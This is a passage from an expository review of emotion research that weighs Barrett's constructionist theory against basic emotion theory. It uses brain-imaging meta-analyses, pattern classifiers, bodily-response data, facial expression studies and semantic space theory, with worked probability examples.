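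As an alternative, Barrett and Theriault describe experiments designed to bring out "structured variation" rather than a single stable pattern. Such experiments could refute the theory, provided that constructionists say in advance what the structure will be. In the example of the hundred people and the snake, they would have to predict whose heart will speed up and whose will slow, using what they know about each person's past, the state of her body and whether she can reach the door. If those predictions were no more accurate than the single prediction that fear makes hearts race, the theory would have failed the test.

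## Do emotion categories have distinct patterns of brain activity?

Two kinds of brain-imaging study seem to contradict each other. Researchers who pool scans from many experiments have not found a region that responds only to fear or only to anger. But algorithms trained on such scans can identify which emotion an experiment was meant to produce far more often than chance. Constructionists usually cite the first result and their critics the second, though Barrett has co-authored papers reporting each.

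Most of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of how active the nearby neurons are. Some older ones use positron emission tomography (PET), which follows a radioactive tracer in the blood. Researchers divide the brain into small cubes called voxels and compare the activity in each when, for example, a person looks at a frightening picture and at a neutral one. They often publish only the coordinates of the activation peaks, where the difference was greatest.

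In a meta-analysis of activation peaks, researchers collect the coordinates of peaks from many studies and check whether the peaks for fear fall in the same places each time, and in different places from the peaks for anger. In pattern classification, researchers train an algorithm to distinguish emotion categories using many measurements at once, then test it on new data. Activity in a region that doesn't distinguish the categories by itself may still help the algorithm when combined with activity in other regions.

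### Looking for a region for each emotion

Vytal and Hamann (2010), in *Neuroimaging Support for Discrete Neural Correlates of Basic Emotions*, pooled 83 PET and fMRI studies of happiness, sadness, anger, fear and disgust. Because the location of a peak of brain activity is only approximate, they treated each peak as the centre of a small probability distribution, and added the distributions together to make a map for each emotion. They then subtracted one map from the other for all ten pairs of emotions, and compared the differences with those from randomly placed peaks.

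Vytal and Hamann found that every pair of emotions differed in activity somewhere in the brain. Activation peaks for fear clustered in the amygdala and the insula, a fold of cortex that helps to represent the state of the body. Peaks for disgust clustered in the insula and the frontal cortex next to it, and those for sadness in the medial frontal cortex. An earlier meta-analysis, which divided the brain into only eight sectors, had failed to distinguish happiness from sadness. Vytal and Hamann distinguished them using the same studies, so their success did not depend only on having more data. They concluded that the results supported basic emotion theory.

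Two years later, in *The brain basis of emotion*, Lindquist, Wager and colleagues (2012) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested four popular pairings: fear with the amygdala, disgust with the insula, anger with the orbitofrontal cortex (behind the eyes), and sadness with the anterior cingulate cortex (near the midline). Strong support for a pairing would require the region to be more active in every instance of the emotion (consistency) and in no other emotion (specificity). No region was specific, because each one that responded to one emotion also responded to at least one other.

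The results did not fit the view that the amygdala is a fear centre. Compared with the rest of the brain, it responded more consistently when people perceived fear, for instance in a face, than when they perceived other emotions. But it did not respond consistently when people were afraid themselves, and it did respond when they felt disgust. The left amygdala was also less likely to respond when people recalled or imagined an emotional event than when something in front of them caused the emotion. Lindquist and colleagues proposed that the amygdala helps to detect important or unpredictable things in the surroundings, which could include a wide-eyed face or a disgusting picture. Their results fit this proposal, but they acknowledged that the constructionist hypothesis had "more flexible empirical requirements" than the one they tested it against.

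The two meta-analyses conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Vytal and Hamann asked whether fear differs from anger anywhere in the brain, while Lindquist and colleagues asked whether any part of the brain responds to only one emotion. Vytal and Hamann's maps would fail that stricter test because the left amygdala appears in the maps for fear, disgust and anger, though the area is about 5,600 cubic millimetres for fear, 1,350 for disgust and 130 for anger. The review *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience* explains that Lindquist and colleagues also compared each emotion with the average of the others. An emotion that differs from anger in one place and from sadness in another may not stand out from an average of the two.

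Vytal and Hamann's result also has a weakness, because they included studies in which people only looked at emotional faces, and a person who sees a frightened face need not be frightened. Vytal and Hamann accept that they cannot say which regions are involved in producing an emotion. The studies with faces made up 24 of the 37 studies of fear but 9 of the 29 studies of disgust. This imbalance does not explain the result, because the emotions still differed when Vytal and Hamann used only the studies with faces.

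A later fMRI experiment compared every emotion category with every other in a single data set. *The neurobiological basis of affect is consistent with psychological construction theory* reports no voxel in the brain that set one category apart. In an analysis limited to regions chosen beforehand, the anterior cingulate cortex was more active in happiness than in anger. The results count against large differences between emotions at particular locations, but testing each location separately cannot rule out a difference in the overall pattern of activity.

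### Predicting an emotion from the whole brain

Wager, Kang and colleagues (2015), in *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses*, looked for such patterns in the peaks from 148 studies with more than 2,000 participants. For each of the same five emotions, their model estimated a set of centres around which the peaks tended to fall, between about 30 and 50 for each emotion. It could then work backwards from the peaks of a new study to the likeliest emotion, using Bayes' rule. If all five emotions are equally likely to begin with, the probability that the study was about fear is

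P(fear | peaks) = P(peaks | fear) ÷ the sum of P(peaks | emotion) over all five emotions.

The researchers left out one study at a time, fitted the model to the others, and had it classify the omitted study. The model's accuracy averaged 66 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

| Emotion | Studies of this emotion that the model identified | Correct answers when the model chose this emotion |
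|---|---|---|
| Anger | 43% | 89% |
| Disgust | 76% | 74% |
| Fear | 86% | 63% |
| Happiness | 59% | 62% |
| Sadness | 65% | 67% |

The model labelled many studies as fear, so it correctly identified most of the fear studies but also mislabelled others as fear. It labelled few studies as anger, but those labels were usually right. The first column therefore doesn't show that fear has a clear pattern and anger a vague one.

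The model might also have learned to recognise the studies' methods instead of emotions. About 90 per cent of the fear studies used visual images, compared with half of the sadness studies. Many of the sadness studies had people recall sad events. Controlling for the method lowered the average accuracy only to 61 per cent. The type of stimulus, such as faces or films, predicted the emotion 32 per cent of the time without any brain data. Differences in method therefore explain some of the model's success, but probably not most of it.

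Activity in a single brain network was not enough to identify an emotion. In the cortex, activity during fear resembled activity during anger, while activity during happiness resembled activity during disgust and sadness. Wager and colleagues took this as evidence against theories in which each emotion has its own dedicated neurons, mostly deep in the brain. It is weaker evidence against versions of basic emotion theory in which each emotion involves a distinctive pattern of widespread activity, since Wager and colleagues found roughly that.

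The researchers also tried to classify the studies as pleasant or unpleasant, and largely failed. This is awkward for constructionists, because pleasantness is part of affect, which they consider an ingredient of emotion. The researchers suggest that neurons for pleasant and unpleasant events lie close together in the same structures, where imaging cannot separate them. This is plausible, and recordings from single neurons support it, but a basic emotion theorist can explain in the same way why imaging has not found a distinct region for fear.

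Wager and colleagues' model predicts which emotion a study investigated, not what one person felt on one occasion. Each study's peaks of brain activity come from a group average, which removes much of the variation among people and episodes that Barrett considers most important. Other researchers have trained classifiers on scans of individuals.

Kassam, Markey and colleagues (2013), in *Identifying Emotions on the Basis of Neural Activation*, asked method actors to put themselves into nine states in the scanner, including anger, fear, envy, pride and lust. Their classifier was much more accurate than chance (11 per cent) when it was trained on the same actor's other trials, when it was trained on other actors, and when it was tested on emotions induced in a different way. However, there were only ten actors, and people trained to summon emotions on demand may do so in unusually regular ways.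 The classifier's success with envy and pride also means that emotions outside the usual basic list can have classifiable brain patterns.

Kragel and LaBar used films and instrumental music to induce contentment, amusement, surprise, fear, anger, sadness and a neutral state in 32 people. A classifier guessing at random among these seven states would be right 14 per cent of the time. *Decoding Spontaneous Emotional States in the Human Brain*, which made further use of their classifiers, gives a reason to think that the classifiers detect more than affect. Their accuracy tracked people's experience of particular emotions, independently of how pleasant or aroused they felt. On average, one accounted for 57 per cent of the variation in the other.

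*Discrete Neural Signatures of Basic Emotions* (Saarimäki et al., 2016) reports on 48 people who watched films or imagined emotional scenes. One experiment had five emotion categories and another six, so the chance levels for identifying the emotion were 20 and 17 per cent. Emotions that felt alike to the participants also had similar patterns of brain activity. This links the patterns to experience, but it is consistent with both theories. A constructionist would expect episodes with similar concepts and affect to have similar brain activity, and a basic emotion theorist would expect similar emotions to share some mechanisms.

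Testing across people and across methods matters because a classifier can succeed by relying on something peculiar to one person or one set of films. Azari, Westlin and colleagues (2020) report in *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* that most researchers have tested across people or across methods, but not both at once. Wager and colleagues are the main exception, since each study they left out of training had its own participants and often its own procedure.

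### How a classifier can succeed without a common feature

An invented example shows how these results could all be true. Suppose researchers record activity in three brain regions during three episodes of fear and three of anger. In the table, 1 means that a region is active and 0 means that it is not.

| Episode | Region A | Region B | Region C | Number active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
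| Fear 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Fear 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Anger 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anger 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Anger 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

No region is active in every episode of fear, and each is also active in an episode of anger. Researchers looking for a consistent and specific fear region, as Lindquist and colleagues did, would report finding none. But each region is active in two-thirds of the fear episodes and one-third of the anger episodes, so researchers who compared the two emotions, as Vytal and Hamann did, would find a difference. A classifier that labels an episode "fear" whenever two regions are active would classify all six episodes correctly.

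The average pattern for fear is two-thirds of full activity in every region. None of the three fear episodes looks like that.

The fear episodes in this example do have a feature in common, since two regions are active in each, but a classifier can do well without one. Suppose there are 25 regions, and each is active, independently of the others, in 60 per cent of fear episodes and 40 per cent of anger episodes. A classifier that used one region would be right 60 per cent of the time. One that labelled an episode "fear" whenever at least 13 regions were active, and "anger" otherwise, would be right about 85 per cent of the time, even though two fear episodes could involve very different regions and some would have fewer than 13 active regions.

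The table can also show why a classifier may work in one laboratory and fail in another. If one laboratory's films happened to produce only Fear 1, Fear 2, Anger 2 and Anger 3, its classifier could identify every case correctly from region A alone. If another laboratory's films produced Fear 3 and Anger 1, the same classifier would get both wrong.

### A summary or a fingerprint?

Clark-Polner, Johnson and Barrett argued in 2016 that pattern classification provides no evidence for basic emotions. On her website, Barrett (2017) explains that a scientist who treats the pattern for anger as its biological marker is "mistaking a summary for the norm". The pattern is a statistical summary of many episodes and may match none of them. She adds that different studies produce different patterns for the same emotion, even when their classifiers are very accurate.

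The invented example shows that the point about averages is correct. A successful classifier therefore does not prove that anger has a fingerprint, a pattern present in every episode of anger and in nothing else. But critics can answer that the classifier must succeed for some reason. Most people in Britain can recognise a Scottish accent, although no single sound occurs in every sentence a Scottish person speaks. They can do it because Scottish speakers talk in similar ways, and those similarities would exist even if nobody had a word for the accent. Likewise, reliable prediction on new data is evidence that episodes of fear have some structure in common.

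Barrett can accept this much, and she already has as a co-author of Wager and colleagues' paper, which concludes that there is "a reliable brain basis for diagnosing instances of each emotion category" in the studies it pooled. The comparison with a Scottish accent does not support the idea that the structure is innate, because accents are learned. The structure might come from an evolved mechanism, but it might also come from similar situations, similar actions or a shared concept, and classifiers cannot distinguish between these sources.

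Barrett's complaint that the patterns differ between studies would be more damaging, because a fear mechanism that worked the same way in everyone ought to produce similar patterns in different laboratories. But Azari and colleagues list ordinary reasons why the patterns might differ, including small samples, different ways of inducing emotion, imperfect alignment between brains, and different algorithms. *A critique of multi-voxel pattern analysis* argues more generally that what a classifier learns is not a reliable guide to what information a brain uses or where that information is. If this is right, two dissimilar maps do not show that fear works differently in two groups of people, nor does one successful map show where fear is.

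Some classifiers may also be detecting thoughts about an emotion. When researchers ask an actor to become afraid, he has the concept of fear in mind whether or not he feels afraid. *More than labels*, a study of how the brain represents emotion words, notes that the regions carrying information about emotion categories overlap with regions that process meaning. This possibility is as much a problem for Adolphs, who distinguishes being afraid from thinking about fear, as it is for Barrett.

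Research on perceiving emotion suggests that the worry is serious. *Modality-specific brain representations during automatic processing of face, voice and body expressions* reports no pattern for any basic emotion that held across faces, voices and bodies. Two earlier studies had found regions with such general patterns, but their participants had to label the emotions they perceived, so the patterns may have come from the labelling. This objection applies less to Kragel and LaBar's instrumental music, which contains no words, though listeners may still have named the mood to themselves.

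### Sorting scans without labels

All these classifiers learn from labels that the researchers supply. An algorithm trained to divide scans into fear, sadness and happiness as well as possible cannot show whether a different division would suit the data better. Azari and colleagues therefore compared this supervised method with an unsupervised one, which groups similar scans without using labels and also estimates the number of groups.

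They used scans of 16 people who had listened to short scenarios and imagined themselves in them. There were 30 scenarios each for fear, sadness and happiness, and everyone heard each scenario twice. Some were deliberately untypical, such as scenarios involving unpleasant happiness. A supervised classifier, trained and tested separately on each person, was right 46 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Because the scenarios repeated, some of this advantage may have come from recognising scenarios rather than emotions.

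The unsupervised algorithm found a single group in eight participants, two groups in six, and three groups in two. Where it found more than one, each group contained a mixture of fear, sadness and happiness. The groups did not match the pleasantness or arousal of the scenarios either, and the researchers could not work out what they reflected.

Azari and colleagues found the same mismatch outside the brain. They analysed heart activity recorded from 46 people in daily life, along with each person's own words for their emotions. A classifier could tell each person's three most common emotion words apart better than chance, but groups formed without labels contained recordings with different emotion words. Self-reported ratings of film clips gave a similar result.

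Azari and colleagues say that their results fit two explanations equally well. Emotion categories may be real and stable but hard to detect among stronger signals, or they may be collections of varied episodes grouped by words. Azari and colleagues therefore do not conclude that the categories exist only in the labels.

An unsupervised algorithm tends to find whatever differs most, which may not be what the researcher is studying. If it sorted a family's photographs, it might separate indoor from outdoor ones, with smiling faces in both groups, but that would not be evidence that smiles aren't real. Azari and colleagues tried to guard against this problem by testing their method on artificial scans, and it did better than chance even when the signal was very weak. But they gave the artificial scans clear categories, so the test does not show that the method could find categories that overlap,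 as emotions probably do.

Their results rule out a simple picture in which fear, sadness and happiness are the most obvious divisions in brain activity. They count equally against the view that affect is the most obvious division.

### What the scanner misses

Studies may have failed to find a fear region partly because the resolution of fMRI is too low. In the studies that Vytal and Hamann pooled, a typical voxel was a cube about 4 millimetres wide. If it contained some neurons that responded only to fear and others that responded only to anger, the voxel would respond to both. The brainstem is especially difficult to image because its structures are so small, and Wager and colleagues think it matters much more to emotion than their results suggest. Basic emotion theorists such as Panksepp locate important parts of the circuits they propose in the brainstem.

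The emotions evoked in imaging studies may also be too weak to show distinct patterns. A person in a scanner has to lie still and knows that nothing will attack her. Wager and colleagues speculate that anger in these studies is more calculated than impulsive. If strong fear engages a mechanism that mild unease does not, most imaging studies would fail to detect it.

But the same conditions can make classifiers look better than they are. Researchers tend to choose typical examples of each emotion, such as snakes and threatening faces for fear, and these resemble one another more than fears in ordinary life do. Wager and colleagues say their model may have identified fear so often because researchers use a narrower range of methods to induce fear than anger. Lindquist and colleagues cite experiments in which preparing to speak in public made the amygdala less active than usual. A classifier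 trained on people looking at snakes would have learned little about that kind of fear.

### Imaging in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have kept both methods but often used richer material. *On joy and sorrow* (Fuentes-Sánchez, Espino-Payá et al., 2025) is a meta-analysis of activation peaks for emotions induced by music. Using music avoids the difficulty with the many face studies in Vytal and Hamann's meta-analysis, though music is better suited to joy and sorrow than to fear or disgust. *Cerebral topographies of perceived and felt emotions* (Saarimäki, Nummenmaa et al., 2025) used films to study both the emotions people perceive and those they feel, which earlier meta-analyses often had to combine.

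*Common and distinct neurofunctional signatures of dynamic naturalistic emotion regulation strategies* (2026) describes a stricter test of a brain pattern. The researchers trained a classifier on 59 people to distinguish negative emotional experience from a control condition, then applied it unchanged to a separate group of 33 people, where it still worked well. This is good evidence that a pattern can carry over to new people. But the pattern is for negative experience in general and does not separate fear from anger. Constructionists would expect to find such a pattern if affect is an ingredient of every emotion.

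Barrett's critics would need the same kind of success with particular emotions, and with more varied examples of each. The two sides now agree that no single brain region is specific to fear, and given the classifier results, there is little doubt that scans contain some information about emotion categories. It is much less certain that a pattern learned from one kind of fear can identify another. Researchers could train a classifier on people looking at snakes or watching frightening films and then, without retraining it, test it on people waiting to give a speech, with angry and excited people for comparison. If it identified the nervous speakers, Barrett could hardly attribute its success to similar pictures in training and testing. If it identified only people looking at something threatening, it would be detecting visible threats, and the critics would still need to find a pattern those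 people share with the speakers.

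## Do faces, bodily responses and reports sort into emotion categories?

Even if brain scanners are too coarse to separate fear from anger, the two might differ in heart activity, facial movements or how people say they feel. Barrett expects all of these to vary from one instance of an emotion to the next, and her critics suspect she overstates the variation. People's reports sort into emotion categories much better than their bodily responses do, so how far the critics are right depends on what researchers measure.

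### Hearts, lungs and sweat glands

The autonomic nervous system regulates the heart, blood vessels, sweat glands and other organs without conscious effort. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018, with Barrett as one of the senior authors) combines about 200 laboratory studies of how this system responds to anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness. The paper reports each result as an effect size, the average change from a resting baseline divided by the standard deviation, so 0.5 means a rise of half a standard deviation.

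They looked for a fingerprint of each emotion in the body, a pattern consistent across studies of that emotion and specific to it. The table gives the average effects for four of their measures. A dash means there were too few studies.

| Measure | Anger | Fear | Disgust | Happiness | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Breathing rate | 1.47 | 0.91 | – | 0.47 | 0.41 |
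| Diastolic blood pressure | 0.57 | 0.14 | – | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Skin conductance responses (sweating) | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

None of these changes was specific to one emotion. Sweating increased about as much in happiness as in anger, and breathing sped up in every emotion with enough data. Diastolic blood pressure, the pressure between heartbeats, rose more on average in anger than in fear, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for fear (−0.31 to 0.60) included the figure for anger.

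Consistency across studies was also low. Siegel and colleagues had enough data to analyse 35 pairings of a bodily measure with an emotion or a neutral condition. The average changed reliably from baseline in 22 pairings, but in 16 of the 35, results varied between studies moderately or substantially more than sampling error would explain. For heart rate in fear, real differences between studies accounted for about 83 per cent of the variation in results.

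They then trained a classifier on all the measures together, as other researchers have done with brain scans. It chose the right category, out of the five emotions and neutral, in 76 of 241 cases (31.5 per cent), compared with 17 per cent for random guessing. But 75 of the cases were anger, so labelling every case "anger" would have been almost as accurate. The classifier correctly identified only 4 of the 37 cases of fear.

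A critic can object that the classifier had little data from each study. On average, a study supplied fewer than two of the bodily measures, and a pattern might show only across several. Single experiments that recorded more measures have distinguished emotions better. Siegel and colleagues describe two that used the same music and films, and bodily patterns distinguished the emotions in each. However, the two experiments found different patterns, which is hard to explain if each emotion has a fingerprint.

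This is strong evidence against fixed bodily fingerprints, but weaker evidence for Barrett's view that the variation is useful, because few of the studies recorded what the situation required of the body. Siegel and colleagues found that laboratory methods and the kinds of people tested explained little of the variation, but acknowledge that they could not test whether it matched those requirements. Their "population hypothesis" is also compatible with a classifier succeeding, so this classifier's failure does little to support it.

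### The dispute over Lench's meta-analysis

Lench, Flores and Bench had found more support for discrete emotions in 2011. They combined 687 studies that compared the effects of happiness, sadness, anger and anxiety on thought, judgement, experience, behaviour and physiology, and concluded that emotions organise all of these. Lindquist, Siegel and colleagues published a constructionist reply, *The Hundred-Year Emotion War*, in 2013.

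They complained that Lench's group had counted any difference between two emotions as support, without predicting its direction. If anger raised heart rate in one study and lowered it in another, both could count as effects of anger. Lench's group had also combined heart rate, skin conductance and other measures into a single category, physiology.

The reply also used Lench's figures to argue for constructionism. The differences between happiness and the three unpleasant emotions were large, with effect sizes from 0.68 to 0.96. The differences among the unpleasant emotions were much smaller, at 0.27 for anger and sadness, 0.26 for anxiety and sadness, and 0.13 for anger and anxiety. In physiology, anger and anxiety differed by only 0.06 across 27 studies, which was not statistically significant. Among the unpleasant emotions, only people's reports of their experience differed consistently.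 Lindquist and colleagues inferred that the inductions had changed people's affect and that concepts accounted for the remaining differences.

The objection to merging measures weakens this inference. If combining unlike measures can hide a difference between anger and anxiety, a difference of 0.06 in the merged measure is poor evidence that the two affect the body alike. The comparisons of behaviour also rested on only four to six studies for each pair of unpleasant emotions. The later meta-analysis by Siegel and colleagues is better evidence because it analysed the measures separately and still found no bodily pattern specific to any one emotion.

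Lindquist and colleagues added that a consistent bodily pattern would not by itself refute constructionism, since people might learn the pattern along with the concept. Someone taught to associate fear with a racing heart could develop that response when afraid. The group is right that a pattern found in adults need not be innate, but this argument makes their theory harder to refute.

### How much does a scowl reveal?

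Barrett reviewed the evidence on faces in an unusual collaboration with Adolphs. Their 2019 paper with other colleagues, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, examined the common belief that particular facial expressions reveal each of six emotions, such as a scowl for anger and a smile for happiness. The review covered more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*.

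Like the study of bodily responses, the review asked about consistency, which it called reliability, and specificity. Scowling is a reliable sign of anger if angry people usually scowl, and a specific one if people seldom scowl when they are not angry. Barrett and colleagues also asked whether findings generalise to other cultures and to life outside the laboratory. Their last criterion was validity, meaning whether the person really is in the emotional state. They say researchers almost never test this.

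An invented example shows why these criteria matter. Suppose a camera records 1,000 moments in an office, and someone is angry in 100 of them. People scowl in 30 of the angry moments and in 90 of the other 900, perhaps because they are concentrating. A scowl is then three times as likely in anger (30 per cent against 10), but the probability that a scowling person is angry is only

P(anger | scowl) = 30 ÷ (30 + 90) = 25 per cent.

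If people scowled in only 9 of the other moments, the probability that a scowling person was angry would be 30 ÷ 39, or about 77 per cent, even though angry people would scowl no more often than before. A scowl can therefore be informative even when its reliability is low.

Barrett and colleagues concluded that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but not reliably or specifically enough for anyone to identify an emotion from a face. In The Times' *Scientists frown at technology’s ability to read facial expressions* (2019), Barrett estimated that angry people scowl about 25 per cent of the time. Pocket's *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions* puts the figure at about 35 per cent for people in urban cultures, including partial scowls.

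*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analyzes photographs in which actors responded to detailed scenarios covering 13 emotion categories. The actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity. Acting an emotion differs from having one, though one might expect actors to exaggerate any standard expression. The three exceptions also show that expressions vary more for some emotions than for others.

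### Expressions as clues

Barrett and colleagues said their review was not a verdict on basic emotion theory, whose defenders no longer hold the common view in its simple form. The psychologist Dacher Keltner, a leading proponent of the theory, wrote with Daniel Cordaro in 2017 that there is "no one-to-one correspondence" between a set of facial or vocal cues and every experience of an emotion. Keltner and other colleagues now propose "upwards of 20 multimodal expressions", which combine movements of the face and body with the voice. An embarrassed person might look down, smile with her lips pressed together and touch her face.

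On this view, each cue makes an emotion more likely without guaranteeing it, and several weak cues together can be strong evidence. Suppose that a scowl, a raised voice and a forward lean in the office are each three times as likely when someone is angry as when they are not, and that the three cues occur independently. The odds of anger begin at 1 to 9. They rise to 3 to 9 with the scowl and to 27 to 9 with all three cues, a probability of 75 per cent. Evidence that faces alone are poor guides to emotion therefore does not refute this kind of theory.

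The theory must also show that the cues occur together. *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding* (2025), a review, reports that people's experiences and expressions generally agree well with each other but less well with their physiology. This supports a theory of expression more than one in which each emotion coordinates the whole body. Barrett and colleagues also point out that many researchers who accept variation still test one facial configuration for each emotion. If a prototype can lose some movements, gain others, and be overridden by social rules about what to show, its defenders need to say how much variation would count against it.

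### Mapping emotions in a semantic space

Keltner and the psychologist Alan Cowen developed semantic space theory partly to move beyond the debate over six facial expressions. They treat emotional responses as points in a space and ask how many dimensions the space needs, where the emotion categories lie in it, and whether those categories have gaps between them or blend gradually into one another. The theory is a middle position because it keeps distinct emotion categories without requiring sharp boundaries.

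Cowen and Keltner's best-known study is *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients* (2017). They collected 2,185 short videos by searching the internet for material that matched 34 emotion categories from earlier theories. Of the 853 participants, some judged which of the 34 emotions a video made them feel, some described their feelings in their own words, and others rated the videos on 14 scales, including pleasantness and arousal.

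To count the dimensions, Cowen and Keltner used split-half canonical correlation analysis. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Divide the judgements of each video into two halves, and calculate the percentage of people in each half who chose each emotion. This gives two tables, X and Y, each with a row for every video and a column for every category.
2. Find a weighted sum of the columns in X and a weighted sum of the columns in Y that correlate as strongly as possible across the videos. In symbols, choose weights a and b to maximise the correlation between Xa and Yb.
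3. Find another pair of weighted sums, uncorrelated with the first, and repeat.
4. Keep each dimension on which the two halves agree more than chance would predict.

A pattern that comes only from the quirks of a few viewers should appear in only one half of the data. Cowen and Keltner found 27 dimensions, which they identified with categories such as admiration, adoration, aesthetic appreciation and amusement. Because there were 34 response options, they could not have found more than 34 dimensions.

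Viewers' judgements of a video also determine its position in the space. A video that nearly everybody finds amusing lies close to other amusing videos, while one that 60 per cent call frightening and 40 per cent horrifying lies between fear and horror. Cowen and Keltner drew the space as a flat map with t-SNE, an algorithm that keeps similar items close together but can distort the larger layout, so the distance between two remote groups means little.

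They found many videos between neighbouring categories and concluded that continuous gradients connect them. But a video may fall between fear and horror either because every viewer felt something in between or because some felt fear and others felt horror. The average pleasantness rating would be intermediate in both cases. The spread of individual ratings is more informative, because it should be wider if viewers were split.

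### Twenty-seven dimensions or three?

Cowen and Keltner claim that the six basic emotions, which include fear and anger, capture at most about 30 per cent of the variance in emotional responses, and that valence (pleasantness) and arousal do no better. If so, researchers who study only these six emotions, or who reduce emotion to valence and arousal, are missing most of that variance.

The percentage depends on whether people choose categories or rate scales, though. If viewers agreed completely and assigned equal numbers of videos to each of 34 categories, their choices would vary equally along 33 dimensions, and a linear model with two dimensions could explain at most 2/33 of the variance, or about 6 per cent. That would be true even if every video were intensely pleasant or unpleasant. If viewers instead rated each video on many scales that all partly reflect pleasantness, the same two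 dimensions could explain most of the variance.

Han and Adolphs used the same videos as Cowen and Keltner, had participants rate their experience on 28 scales, and found three dimensions: valence, arousal and a new one they called generalizability. Lin, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Structure of Emotion*, attribute the difference in results mainly to the analysis. Han and Adolphs kept the few dimensions that explained most of the variance and checked them on separate data, while Cowen and Keltner kept every dimension that was statistically reliable, however little variance it explained.

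Lin and colleagues, who include Adolphs, call both approaches defensible. They suggest that their three dimensions describe people's experience, while the 27 describe distinctions people can reliably draw between emotion concepts. This division is somewhat doubtful, because rating a feeling on 28 verbal scales also requires concepts. But they are right that a small difference can be real. Viewers may tell awe from admiration every time, even if both are pleasant and moderately arousing.

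The more serious objection is that the structure in the ratings may come from the response options. Barrett and her co-authors argued in 2018 that Cowen and Keltner's method measures how well ratings fit categories chosen beforehand and does not uncover the dimensions behind the ratings. The choice of videos adds to the problem, since Cowen and Keltner found them by searching for the same categories. Azari and colleagues, who failed to recover the categories from film ratings without labels, took those ratings from Cowen and Keltner's study.

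Cowen and Keltner have a partial answer, because some participants described their feelings in their own words instead of choosing from a list. But those participants still had to put their feelings into language, and two people may have different words for the same feeling. *Building bridges to emotion* (2026) found that Iranian viewers gave clearly different profiles of emotion ratings to different categories of film clip. This is useful for choosing films, but a viewer who recognises a sad film may report sadness partly because she knows what such a film should make her feel.

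### Faces and voices across cultures

The evidence for semantic space theory includes studies of expressions as well as verbal reports. According to *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding*, Cowen, Keltner and their colleagues found that brief vocal sounds, such as a gasp or a sigh, convey at least 24 kinds of emotion, again with gradients between them. They reported a similar number for expressions of the face and body. These studies measured what listeners and viewers recognised, so they are more direct evidence of shared ways of interpreting expressions than of what the person making them felt.

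Cowen and his colleagues also studied faces outside the laboratory. They trained a neural network on people's emotion ratings of 186,744 YouTube clips, then used it to examine six million videos from 144 countries. Sixteen kinds of facial expression occurred more often in particular contexts, such as weddings, sports competitions or fireworks, and the associations were similar around the world.

These results count against the idea that cultures share no associations between facial expressions and events. But they do not show that observers can identify a person's emotion from their face. With six million videos, even a weak association will be statistically reliable, and an expression can be more common at weddings than elsewhere even if most guests never make it. The network also learned its categories from human raters, and nobody asked the people in the videos how they felt.

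*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* comes closer to linking faces with feelings. Participants in North America, Europe and Japan recorded 45,231 videos of themselves reacting to emotional material. The researchers identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguished emotional experiences. But they had told participants to react expressively, so the expressions may have been clearer and more conventional than in ordinary life.

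Older cross-cultural work has a similar weakness. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a 2026 review, describes how Ekman asked people in Papua New Guinea to show the face they would make if, for instance, their child had died. Americans recognised many of these poses, but a pose shows what people think an expression looks like. When researchers later asked Himba people in Namibia to sort photographs of faces without giving them emotion words, the Himba grouped them differently from Americans.

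*The Universality of Emotion* (Irish, 2025) cites a survey in which 88 per cent of emotion researchers saw compelling evidence for universals in some aspect of emotion. Barrett could agree with them, since people everywhere face some of the same problems. The associations in the YouTube study are therefore a problem for her theory only if they are stronger than shared situations and media would produce. Researchers have not yet worked out how strong an association to expect from those alone.

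### Do the gradients favour either side?

Gradients between emotions are a problem for a version of basic emotion theory that treats fear and horror as separate programs, each of which the brain either runs or does not. They are less of a problem for Keltner, who accepts more than 20 emotions and expects them to blend. The finding of 27 dimensions counts against the traditional list of six because the list leaves out distinctions people reliably make. It does not show that each distinction has its own evolved mechanism.

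Constructionists expect people to draw boundaries between emotions where none exist in nature, so the gradients fit their view. The 30 per cent figure for valence and arousal counts only against a purely dimensional theory, which Barrett does not hold.

Their results do challenge Barrett's account of what emotion categories are. If people in distant countries attach similar meanings to the same vocal sounds, and make similar faces in similar contexts, emotion categories have more shared structure across cultures than we would expect if they were like money. Barrett can explain some of that structure by shared goals, but that brings her closer to Adolphs's functionalism.

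The 2025 review proposes to resolve the deadlock by recording experience, context, physiology and expression together in everyday life, and using neural networks to find the relations among them. This would correct the main fault of the bodily data, which is that most studies measured only one or two responses. But a network trained on people's emotion words may only reproduce the categories in those words. To avoid that, researchers could train a network to predict what a person does next from their bodily responses, face and situation, and then test whether adding the person's emotion word improves the prediction.

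## Does variation in the brain rule out emotion mechanisms?

Critics could accept that instances of fear differ in the brain, heart and face, and still reject Barrett's conclusion that no mechanism specific to fear produces them. One mechanism might work through different neurons, there might be several fear mechanisms, or each person might develop their own.

### Different neurons, same outcome

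Degeneracy is the ability of structurally different mechanisms to produce the same outcome. The genetic code is degenerate, for example, because four different three-letter DNA sequences all lead a cell to add the same amino acid, glycine, to a protein. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (Sajid, Parr and colleagues, 2020) describes degeneracy in the brain as a "many-to-one" relation between structure and function. Degeneracy can explain why two brain injuries together sometimes do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. If either of two regions can support a task, a person may still be able to do it after losing one region, but not after losing both.

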